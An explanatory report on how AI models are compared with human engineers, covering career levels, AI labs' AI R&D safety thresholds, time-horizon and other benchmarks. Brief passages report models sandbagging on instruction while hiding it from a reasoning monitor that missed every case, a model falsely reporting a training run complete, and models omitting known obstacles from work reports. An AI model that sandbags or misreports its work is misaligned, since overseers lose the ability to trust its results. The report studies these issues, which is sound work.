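# Measuring whether AI models can do a human engineer's work

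## What is being compared when a model is compared with an engineer?

AI developers, outside evaluators and employers compare AI models with human engineers to find out how much of an engineer's job the models can do. They usually compare by career level, asking whether a model works as well as a junior or a senior engineer. This matters in practice because models already write a large share of the code at some companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 50% for new code at Google. But the share of code that models write doesn't measure how much of the job they can do, and "as good as a junior engineer" can mean several different things.

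### Basic terms

A model here is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text and code to produce text and code on request. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, sometimes for hours. It opens files, runs commands, reads the output and picks the next step. The scaffold is the software that supplies the tools, the memory and the repeated attempts.

Scaffolds can change a result a good deal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that, on one task, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 made a piece of code 190 times faster with the standard scaffold and 427 times faster with an experimental one.

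A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presents SWE-bench as a standard test of software engineering. In SWE-bench, the model receives a real codebase and bug report, and must write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. This often happens somewhat below 100%, because some tasks are ambiguous or have no solution.

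A human baseline is the time people take, or the score they get, on the same task as the model, either measured or estimated. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up some training code, and estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. Without that estimate, a model's score would be hard to interpret.

Uplift is the gain in output from using AI, relative to a stated alternative. The alternative must be stated because an engineer's gain over working with no AI will usually be larger than the gain over working with last year's model.

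### What engineers do

Writing new code is only the most visible part of a software engineer's job. GitLab's public *Development Department Career Framework* lists what the software company expects of its staff. GitLab also expects an intermediate engineer to write tests with every change, review colleagues' code, estimate how long work will take, track down performance problems, fix security faults, and ask for help when a task takes longer than planned.

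AI companies employ such people too, alongside two research roles. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 expert workshop, distinguishes the two research roles by their typical tasks. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing power. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, find and fix bugs, look for efficiency gains and build datasets. The roles overlap in practice.

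AI R&D is the research and engineering work of building and improving AI systems, but authors define its scope differently. Toner and colleagues count work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, including the design of better hardware. Chan and colleagues also count safety and security research. The meaning of a claim that models do some fraction of AI R&D therefore depends on the definition used. Chan and colleagues also point out that current benchmarks mostly test software engineering and test the choice of research ideas much less.

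### Career ladders

Large technology companies rank their engineers by level, which governs pay and responsibility. (Start-ups often have no well-defined levels, according to *Career progression*, a guide for people weighing job offers.) The main difference between the lower levels is how much the employer leaves for the engineer to work out. According to *The Software Engineer's Career Ladder*, an engineer's blog post, a junior engineer builds a tightly defined feature, a mid-level engineer builds a vaguely defined one, a senior engineer works out how to solve a known problem, and a staff engineer takes a goal and finds the problems worth solving.

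Companies' own documents follow much the same pattern. At Dropbox, an entry-level engineer carries out defined tasks with specific guidance from a manager (*IC1 Software Engineer*). For Dropbox engineers who specialise in testing, the problem is still defined at the second level, but the engineer finds the solution independently (*IC2 Software Development Engineer in Test*). At the third level, the problems themselves are ambiguous and open-ended (*IC3 Software Development Engineer in Test*). GitLab makes the same distinction between intermediate engineers, who deliver work given clear requirements, and senior engineers, who deliver it even when the requirements are unclear.

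A slow database query shows the difference. Suppose an online shop has a page that lists a customer's past orders. The page sends a request, or query, to the shop's database, and the answer takes eight seconds because the database reads through every order the shop has ever received. An index, a sorted lookup structure like the one at the back of a book, would let the database go straight to the right rows.

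A junior engineer would receive this job nearly solved, as an instruction to add an index on the customer column. A mid-level engineer would be told only that the page must load within a second, and would have to trace the delay to the query, then choose between an index, a rewritten query and a stored copy of the results. A senior engineer might start from complaints that the shop "feels slow" and have to find out what customers mean. A staff engineer might conclude that the team should leave the page alone, because the company plans to replace the whole ordering system next year.

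Anthropic uses three assignments to illustrate how its employees' work changes with seniority. Early on, an employee fixes a broken export button. With more experience, they investigate why a network slows down under heavy load. The most senior employees decide what the team should build next quarter.

On many career ladders, that last step, deciding which problems are important, comes after the senior level. O'Reilly's *What Would You Say You Do Here?*, the opening chapter of a book on staff engineers, places it one rung above senior. A senior engineer's manager may still advise on which problems are important, whereas a staff engineer tells the manager what is important at least as often as the manager tells them. A claim that a model works "at senior level" therefore needs to specify whether the model also chooses problems or only solves the ones it is given.

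Level labels add to the confusion because the same label can mean different levels at different companies. ShiftMag's *Microsoft Engineering Levels and Salaries*, a trade-press comparison that offers only rough equivalents, gives the entry level as L3 at Google, E3 at Meta, L4 at Amazon and 59–60 at Microsoft. At Google, L4 is the mid-level. Titles at the top also differ. Amazon has principal engineers but no staff engineers, according to End of Line Blog's *Software engineer career levels*.

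In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports a survey about replacing "an entry-level Research Scientist or Engineer" and then sums up the answers by saying that the model is not "a drop-in L4". Both phrases evidently refer to the same level. On Google's ladder, however, L4 is one level above entry level, so a reader who has that ladder in mind would think Anthropic had set a higher standard than it did.

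A deeper difficulty is that employers designed these ladders for people, whose skills tend to arrive in a certain order. Someone who can plan a team's next quarter could almost certainly have fixed the export button years earlier, and an engineer who is brilliant at speeding up code can probably also be trusted to report honestly whether a test run has finished. An employer can therefore infer a lot about an engineer from a few demonstrated skills, but the same inference is much weaker for a model. No single rung describes a worker like Mythos Preview, which passed the human-performance thresholds on nearly all of Anthropic's automated research tasks but, in a session described in its system card, reported a training run as complete after mistaking the run's target for its actual progress.

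### Three different claims

The statement that a model can do an engineer's work is regularly used to make three different claims. It can mean that the model can do some of an engineer's tasks, that it can replace an engineer, or that it makes engineers, or a whole organisation, faster.

The task claim is the easiest to test. An evaluator gives an agent the shop's code and a description of the slow page, lets it work, and checks whether the page now loads within a second and the old tests still pass. Repeating the trial shows how often the agent succeeds, and nine successes in ten is evidence of how well it does tasks of this kind. But the evaluator noticed the problem, judged it worth fixing, wrote the description and decided what would count as success, all of which somebody on the shop's staff would normally do.

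The replacement claim covers that remaining work. A drop-in replacement could take over a whole job at a stated level, with no more supervision than a person in that job would need. At entry level, it would receive the query as an assignment from a manager rather than as a neat exercise. It would ask sensible questions, notice that the new index slows down the nightly import of orders, tell the team, and then review a colleague's code. At higher levels, it would have to pick the slow page out of a list of twenty complaints. Mythos Preview's reported weaknesses compared with an L4 included managing ambiguous week-long tasks and understanding the organisation's priorities, which a test on one query would not reveal.

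However, an employer may hire fewer junior engineers even if no model can do a junior's whole job. If a senior engineer with several agents can do the well-specified work that three juniors used to do, the employer may leave the junior posts empty. Job losses are therefore poor evidence that a model can replace an engineer.

For the acceleration claim, the engineer stays and the question is how much sooner the work gets done. Suppose the query takes eight hours without AI: one hour to agree what is wrong, four to find the cause and write the fix, and three for review, testing and release. An agent cuts the four hours to half an hour. That part of the work is now eight times faster, but the whole job still takes four and a half hours, so the engineer is only about 1.8 times faster. The general rule is Amdahl's law:

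overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work that AI speeds up, and s is the factor by which AI speeds up that work. If p is one half, the engineer's overall speed can at most double, even if AI makes that half instant.

Organisations run into the same limit. If every engineer submits twice as many changes, the changes pile up waiting for review. Anthropic reports that human code review became a new bottleneck at the company as its staff began to produce more code.

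Anthropic argues that doubling its headcount, or the amount of code each person can write in an hour, would fall well short of doubling the pace of AI progress, because extra research effort brings diminishing returns. For example, if the rate of progress grew with the square root of effort, doubling the rate would take four times the effort. A company's overall pace also cannot show whether it sped up because of AI, new hires or more computers.

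People disagree about how closely a model's ability to accelerate AI research is tied to its ability to replace researchers. In principle, a model with a few extraordinary skills could greatly accelerate the research without being able to replace any researcher. Anthropic considers this unlikely by default, because so much talent and computing power already goes into improving models that narrow help would rarely make a dramatic difference. That argument is reasonable but unproven. The link seems stronger in the other direction. If a model could replace researchers, a company with enough computing power could run many copies of it in parallel and around the clock, as Chan and colleagues note. People still disagree about whether computing power would limit the gains.

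### Why the answer matters

Some AI companies base safety decisions on whether a model can do a human engineer's work. Anthropic, for instance, has set a capability threshold for models that could substitute for its entire research staff or roughly double the pace of AI progress. Toner and colleagues give two reasons for concern about such models: people understand and control less of the research as AI takes over more of it, and faster research would leave companies, governments and the public less time to notice a dangerous capability and respond.

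The answer helps employers decide how many juniors to hire and how many experienced people to keep for checking the output. Forecasters need it too. OpenAI aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, and anyone judging whether it has succeeded must first decide which of the three claims the phrase refers to. Better data may not settle the larger forecasting dispute. Participants with strong views at the July 2025 workshop mostly expected either rapid automation or an early plateau, and Toner and colleagues warn that the two groups could read the same evidence differently because they make different assumptions about how research works.

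### Five kinds of evidence

Evaluators and companies draw on five kinds of evidence:

- In timed tasks, a model attempts work for which evaluators know or can estimate how long a skilled person takes.
- In reviews of the work, experienced engineers read what the model produced and decide whether they would accept it from a colleague.
- In staff surveys, people who use a model at work estimate how much it helps them, or judge whether it could do a colleague's job.
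- In experiments, researchers assign people or tasks at random to work with or without AI and compare the results.
- Work records are the traces that ordinary work leaves in a company's systems, such as who or what wrote each piece of code and how often a person had to step in.

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures of AI R&D automation and argue that none is adequate alone, so they are mostly useful in combination. Timed tasks and reviews are mainly evidence about the task claim, while experiments are mainly evidence about acceleration. The replacement claim is the hardest to assess. In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was not close to substituting for its researchers and engineers. It based this mainly on experience of using the model in daily work, and acknowledged that the basis for such a judgement is hard to make clear to outsiders.

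## Which level of engineer do AI companies' safety policies use as a threshold?

OpenAI's threshold is based on a mid-career research engineer, and Anthropic's was based on an entry-level researcher until early 2026. Anthropic now looks at the speed of AI progress instead, and Google DeepMind looks at both that speed and the work of whole research teams. In their published safety policies, all three companies commit to stronger safeguards or further analysis when a model reaches their capability threshold for AI R&D. These thresholds differ so much that a model could cross one company's and stay well below another's.

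### The wording of the thresholds

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its Responsible Scaling Policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. "Remote-only" limited the comparison to work that can be done on a computer.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, no longer uses an entry-level researcher as the threshold. The threshold is now a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, with two years of progress happening in one. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it also counted a model as meeting the threshold if it could substitute for the company's entire research staff. The new threshold is higher than the old one, because a model could do all of a laboratory's junior jobs without coming close to doubling its pace of progress. The change probably did not affect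 the verdict on Mythos Preview, since Anthropic also concluded that the model was not a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement, which OpenAI defines as an AI system's ability to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. A model reaches the lower level, High, if its impact is equivalent to "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what those researchers could do in 2024.

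The upper level, Critical, is fully automated AI R&D, and either of two indicators is enough to reach it. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, at a pace OpenAI can sustain for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from o1 to o3 taking only four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace.

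At the High level, OpenAI requires stricter security controls. At the Critical level, it must halt further development until it has specified sufficient safeguards. OpenAI says self-improvement may be starting to accelerate at High, so the large investments in safety and security that Critical would require need to be well advanced by then.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has two thresholds for machine-learning R&D. A model reaches one if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate, so Google DeepMind could declare that threshold met only after the speedup had happened. A model reaches the other if it could fully automate the work of any Google research team that improves AI algorithms, at a similar cost.

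### Replacing, assisting and accelerating

Suppose a laboratory employs 100 researchers, ten of whom are new hires. A model that could do the new hires' jobs would cross Anthropic's old threshold even if it barely sped up the laboratory's research.

A different model might write and debug experiments very well when a researcher explains what to build, but fail at a vague week-long assignment. It could not replace a single new hire. It might still give each of the 100 researchers as much help as a good mid-career engineer would, which would put it at OpenAI's High level. A model may well match a mid-career engineer in this assisting role before it can replace an entry-level researcher, even though the mid-career standard sounds harder, because a researcher sets the assistant's tasks and catches its mistakes.

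Neither model would necessarily double the pace of progress. The second model speeds up only part of each researcher's work, and the laboratory's experiments still have to wait for computing power, so Amdahl's law limits how much the model can add.

The 2024 baseline is also hard to measure. OpenAI's staff have used steadily better models since then, so OpenAI has to estimate how they would work today with 2024 tools. For researchers who joined later, the company has no 2024 record on which to base that estimate.

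### How OpenAI tests for its High level

OpenAI (2025) first applied the current framework in April 2025, to its models o3 and o4-mini. One test used 97 multiple-choice questions and 18 coding problems from the company's own job interviews for research engineers. Both models solved the coding problems almost perfectly. OpenAI did not conclude that they could do the job, noting that an interview problem takes about an hour, whereas real machine-learning research takes from a month to more than a year.

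The next test was closer to an engineer's job because it used real pull requests, which are proposed code changes that engineers submit for colleagues to review. For each trial, OpenAI took a pull request by one of its employees, restored the code to its state before the change, and gave an agent a written description of the change. The agent edited the files, and hidden tests checked the result. o3 passed 44% of the time and o4-mini 39%.

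OpenAI also used PaperBench, in which an agent must reproduce 20 published AI papers by writing the code from scratch and running the experiments. o4-mini scored 24% and o3 scored 18%. OpenAI concluded that the models could competently carry out well-specified coding tasks, but that their poor results on more realistic or open-ended work suggested they were below the High threshold.

These are rule-out evaluations. A model that can't reproduce ordinary pull requests is unlikely to be as useful as a mid-career engineer, so a low score is informative. A high score is much less informative, as the results on the interview questions showed. As models improve, they eventually stop getting low scores, and the evaluations can no longer rule out that they are as useful as a mid-career engineer.

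OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) explains why the company replaced two of its tests. Models were saturating Monorepo-Bench, an internal test in which they implement requested code changes. OPQA, a set of questions about real research bottlenecks at OpenAI, turned out to contain some problems that nobody could have solved under the test conditions, which made the overall scores hard to interpret.

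The new suite has five parts. Four of them test skills that model-builders need:

- writing fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware;
- speeding up the training of a small language model;
- improving an existing model through further training, within five hours;
- solving machine-learning competition problems.

The remaining part is the closest to daily work at OpenAI. It contains 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41. This was clearly better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but below what OpenAI calls its indicative threshold for High. OpenAI chose debugging because bugs waste computing power and delay research, and because finding them often means searching through large amounts of information without building anything new. It therefore expects debugging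 to be an early sign of research ability.

The debugging score is hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't report how well engineers new to the experiments do on the same 41 bugs. The researchers who first fixed the bugs presumably knew their own experiments well. A capable mid-career engineer without that knowledge might also fail on nine of the bugs.

OpenAI defines High by how much a model helps its researchers, but all five tests measure what a model can do alone. A model that fails a fifth of the debugging tasks could still save researchers a lot of time, and one that passes nearly all of them could save little if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run.

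A rule-out evaluation also assumes that the model is trying to do well. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do badly on Monorepo-Bench and hide it, and a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught none of these cases. Because the model was following instructions, the result is not evidence that it underperformed deliberately on the self-improvement tests. But OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably, which weakens any verdict based on a low score.

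### The verdicts so far

The table lists the main determinations by date. The Anthropic and Google DeepMind verdicts are based on each company's own thresholds, so "no" does not mean the same thing in every row.

| Date | Model | Threshold | Reached? | Main evidence and stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | High | No | 44% and 39% on employees' pull requests; results "suggest" that the models lack the capabilities |
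| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Entry-level researcher | No | Research tasks and the opinions of staff who had used the model |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind) | Machine-learning R&D | No | Research-engineering tasks |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Two years' progress in one | No | Daily use by staff; "not close" to substituting for them, on a basis that is hard to show to outsiders |
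| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | High | No | 78.05% on research bugs, below the indicative threshold; no probability given |
| 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | High | No | Slightly lower debugging scores than their predecessors |
| By late November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | High | Yes | A plain statement that the model "meets" the threshold |
| By late November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | High | No | A plain statement that it does not |

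GPT-6.2 appears to be the first model that any of the three companies has declared to have reached an AI R&D threshold. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary that quotes the system card at length, credits OpenAI with admitting the result. OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as its first externally deployed model to meet the High level, which leaves open whether an internal model met it earlier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company had already held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

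By OpenAI's definition, then, a model now has the same effect as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. OpenAI's statement concerns help for people who still direct the work, so it doesn't imply that GPT-6.2 Astra could hold a mid-career engineer's job. The card also gives evidence against replacement. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were both more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work.

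The declaration also probably added little to what OpenAI already had to do. Under the 2025 wording, the only requirement at High for self-improvement is a set of security controls. The same controls are already compulsory for any model at High in biology and chemistry, as GPT-6 Astra was and GPT-6.2 Astra is. The declaration is therefore little evidence of how OpenAI would behave if a declaration required it to stop work.

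A better precedent comes from cybersecurity, where the framework also has a Critical level. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra might reach that level. OpenAI paused the internal work that didn't comply with its new safeguards, added monitoring and other protections, and released Astra in September with the Critical rating. A Critical rating for self-improvement might likewise lead to a pause and new safeguards rather than a lasting stop.

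### Are the thresholds too high?

Critics of the Critical level argue that its lagging indicator would be met far too late. If "several months" means six, OpenAI would by then have made thirty months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate, because the indicator requires five times that pace. The total would be higher still, since progress would have sped up before reaching the fivefold pace. The leading indicator may not help much, because a superhuman AI research scientist would already be better at the work than the people supposed to supervise it.

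OpenAI's framework has no step between a good assistant and fully automated research, and most of the change that worries people would happen in that gap. OpenAI argues that the High threshold exists to give earlier warning, and models did reach High first. Anthropic's threshold of a twofold acceleration is more cautious than OpenAI's fivefold one, but Anthropic dropped its entry-level researcher threshold, which a model would probably have crossed sooner.

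Another complaint is that OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The reasoning is that one company's restraint achieves little if the same danger already exists elsewhere. But the least careful developer can then weaken the standard for the rest, so the threshold is a weaker commitment than it looks.

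### Are they too vague?

One of OpenAI's conditions for tracking a risk in this way is that it can measure the relevant capability. The self-improvement thresholds meet that condition poorly. OpenAI does not specify how much experience makes an engineer "mid-career", how much a "highly performant" one would contribute, or which test would identify a superhuman research scientist. "Generational model improvement" is also unclear, because how much one named model improves on the last depends partly on when a company decides to release it.

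The loose wording also affects the reporting. In the main text of the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI compares the debugging result with the High threshold. In the appendix of 22 September, it describes the same model's result as below "the Critical threshold". Both statements may be true, but the appendix doesn't show how close the model came to High, which was the lower threshold and the one that mattered.

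One suggestion is to replace the prose with a number, such as a time horizon of two months, roughly what a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a stated probability. The number would be easier to check than the present wording, but only if evaluators had enough tasks that take people two months, and such a set would be slow and expensive to build. The companies also have a fair reason to be somewhat vague, because a precise test can saturate within a year or prove faulty, as Monorepo-Bench and OPQA did, and a policy tied to either would have needed rewriting. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its whole framework, so the 2025 wording may not last.

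### Should companies judge themselves?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. In November 2026, OpenAI described this arrangement more loosely, writing that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the committee. Everyone involved belongs to OpenAI or its governing foundation.

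Outside testers play a larger part in risk categories other than self-improvement. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had the non-profit SecureBio test biological capabilities and the security firm Irregular test cyber capabilities, but OpenAI's section on self-improvement contains only its own tests. This is the weakest point in the record, because the company that would have to halt development also writes the test, sets the pass mark and interprets the result.

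Secrecy partly explains the lack of outside evaluators. The most realistic tests use OpenAI's private code and failed experiments, and in 2025 the company didn't let models browse the internet during the pull-request test because it feared its code would leak. That risk justifies choosing outside evaluators carefully and binding them to confidentiality, but it hardly justifies having none. METR, an independent evaluator, has already reviewed Anthropic's staff surveys on whether a model could replace a colleague.

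The best evidence may be the unwritten impressions of people who have used the model, as it was when Anthropic judged Mythos Preview. Someone who has used a model for a month has seen hundreds of small failures, such as misread instructions, fixes in the wrong place, and confident reports that turned out to be false. Each failure looks trivial when written down, but the overall impression may be more reliable than a saturated benchmark. However, an outsider can't easily distinguish it from the impression of someone who wants the model released.

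OpenAI has proposed a measure that would be easier to compare between companies. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests that developers base shared capability thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, and a lower figure is better:

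perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each piece of text)

Two companies could compute perplexity on the same text and compare the results, which they cannot do with "mid-career research engineer". But no known formula converts perplexity into an amount of engineering work, so someone would still have to decide what perplexity counts as dangerous. OpenAI accepts that interpreting any such standard will require some judgement.

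## How is a model's test result converted into hours of human work?

Some test results, unlike perplexity, can be expressed in hours of human work. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR calculates for success rates of 50% and 80%. Anthropic equates particular scores on a few research tasks with hours of human work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has worked with METR on a test in which a model rebuilds a whole program, a task that might take an engineer weeks. All of these depend on measuring or estimating how long the work takes a person, and much of the uncertainty comes from that step.

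### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR's suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. Each task is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. According to METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model.

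METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. For two people, that is the square root of the product of their times. If one finishes in one hour and the other in four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. A single slow tester therefore has less influence on the result.

The model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check the suspicious runs. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve is S-shaped and falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks to nearly zero on very long ones:

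P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the probability of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which the probability is 0.8. Because the formula uses a logarithm, the step from one hour to two counts the same as the step from ten hours to twenty.

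### Claude Opus 4.5 as a worked example

In December 2025, METR's values for Claude Opus 4.5 were 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Those two points are enough to recover the whole curve. Going from 27 to 289 minutes takes 3.42 doublings, and a success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so:

β = ln(4) / log₂(289/27) = 1.386 / 3.42 ≈ 0.405

Since exp(−0.405) is about 0.67, each doubling of a task's length cuts the model's odds of success by a third. An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer than 289 minutes, which gives:

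P(8 hours) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.405 × 0.73)) ≈ 0.43

The same calculation gives the other values in this table.

| Time the task takes a person | Implied success rate of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 63% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The curve falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a model with a horizon of under five hours would still complete 22% of tasks that take a person a full working week. However, METR's suite at the time had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, so this figure is mostly extrapolation.

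The formula gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result completely. An employer who needs work to be right nearly every time can't learn much from the 50% horizon.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work on its own, as people often assume. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. A 50% success rate is an average, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would therefore have helped with only some of its failures.

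The Opus 4.5 values are now out of date. In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that its suite could not reliably measure anything longer. Naam's critique, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), reads the model's 80% horizon off METR's chart as four hours. METR released a new round of measurements that month in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new round includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

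### Anthropic's scores with hours attached

Anthropic's research suites contain far fewer tasks than METR's, and several have no maximum score. For example, a task might be to make code run as fast as possible. Anthropic converts certain scores into hours based on how long a skilled person would need to reach them.

| Task | Human equivalent | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
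| Speeding up low-level chip code (best result) | 4× = 1 hour; 200× = 8 hours; 300× = 40 hours | 252× | 190× | 399× |
| Forecasting a series of numbers (error, so lower is better) | below 5.3 = 40 hours | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 |
| Speeding up language-model training (average result) | above 4× = 4–8 hours | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× |
| Training a four-legged robot (highest score) | above 12 = 4 hours | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
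| Writing a compiler, which translates code for a machine (complex tests passed) | 90% = 40 hours | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |

These hours are hard to compare with METR's, because a time horizon summarises successes and failures on more than a hundred tasks, while each row here converts a score on a single task. The chip-code score is also the best of the model's attempts, so it tends to overstate how well the model usually does.

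Changing only the scaffold, from standard to experimental, raised Opus 4.6's chip-code result from less than eight hours of human work to more than forty.

Scores above the highest threshold also can't be converted into hours. Mythos Preview's 51.9× on the training task is about thirteen times the threshold for four to eight hours of work, but it would be wrong to multiply those hours by thirteen, because speed-ups get harder to find as the easy ones run out. On the chip code, for example, Anthropic allows a person eight hours to reach 200× and another 32 hours for the next 100×.

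Anthropic used these suites as rule-out evaluations, which are informative only while models fail them. Opus 4.5 was already well past the threshold on the training task. Mythos Preview passed every four-hour and eight-hour threshold and two of the three forty-hour ones, failing only the compiler task. Anthropic concluded that the suite no longer provided evidence that a model was below its capability threshold. It published the scores to compare models but did not use them in its April 2026 determination.

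Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was not a replacement for an entry-level researcher, even though two of its test results were each worth forty hours of human work. So the company evidently did not treat those forty hours as equivalent to a week in the job.

### Rebuilding whole programs

Epoch AI and METR designed the MirrorCode benchmark to find out how large a software project a model can finish alone. The model can run an existing program from the command line but can't see its source code or use the internet. It has to write a new program that produces exactly the same output, including on tests it never sees while working, so a table of memorised answers would fail. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes 25 target programs, ranging from small utilities to cryptography tools and interpreters for programming languages.

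The best-known result involves gotree, a toolkit that biologists use to work with evolutionary trees. It has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes that rebuilding it would take an engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing one on a rarely used command for editing dates, so strictly speaking no model has solved the task.

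Epoch AI gives models much larger budgets than most coding benchmarks do. Many benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10 a task, which can make a model look incapable of long work when it has only reached the spending limit. One MirrorCode attempt cost $2,600 and ran for 19 days without human help.

Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate, at 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the benchmark's developers as saying that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%, and only on simpler programs such as a calendar utility. Epoch AI now leaves the small programs off its leaderboard and has changed the budgets, so scores there aren't directly comparable with the original ones.

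The target programs are open source, so the models probably saw many of them in training, and Epoch AI accepts that memorisation may have raised the scores. It can't be the whole explanation, because models rebuilt several programs for which Epoch AI found no signs of memorisation. They also failed to rebuild some programs for which it did find signs.

The estimate of 2 to 17 weeks is a bigger problem for converting the result into human work. The upper end is 8.5 times the lower end, or about three doublings. If the length of task that models can do doubles every four months, as METR's earlier measurements suggested, the range covers about a year of AI progress. The gotree result is impressive anywhere in that range, but we can't tell from it whether a model is ahead of the trend.

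MirrorCode is also an unusual project, because whoever does it can settle almost any question about what the new program should do by checking the original. An engineer building something new has no finished version to consult. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, an online critique of METR's suite, a commenter who had worked on MirrorCode for METR said it had turned out to be less representative of METR's existing tasks. Its results therefore can't simply be used to extend the time-horizon chart into weeks.

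### Whose hours are they?

METR's testers have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities, but they are new to the code they work on. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, and says its task lengths probably overstate how long an expert would need.

A contractor who has never seen the online shop's code might need a day to find the query that slows the page and fix it safely. The engineer who wrote the page might know where to look and finish in an hour. METR would record the task as a day's work, but giving it to a model would save the shop only an hour of its own engineer's time.

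Naam says that an expert in a particular field may be up to ten times as fast as a generally skilled programmer. At that rate, Opus 4.5's horizon of 289 minutes would be about half an hour of a maintainer's time. Comparing the model with a newcomer is still a fair test of skill, because the model also starts without context, but it is much less useful to an employer who wants to know how much of an experienced engineer's week a model can take over.

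By contrast, METR's rule of counting only successful attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. If three people give up on a task and a fourth finishes it in four hours, the task counts as four hours long. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) introduced a correction that treats a task as longer when fewer people succeed at it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%.

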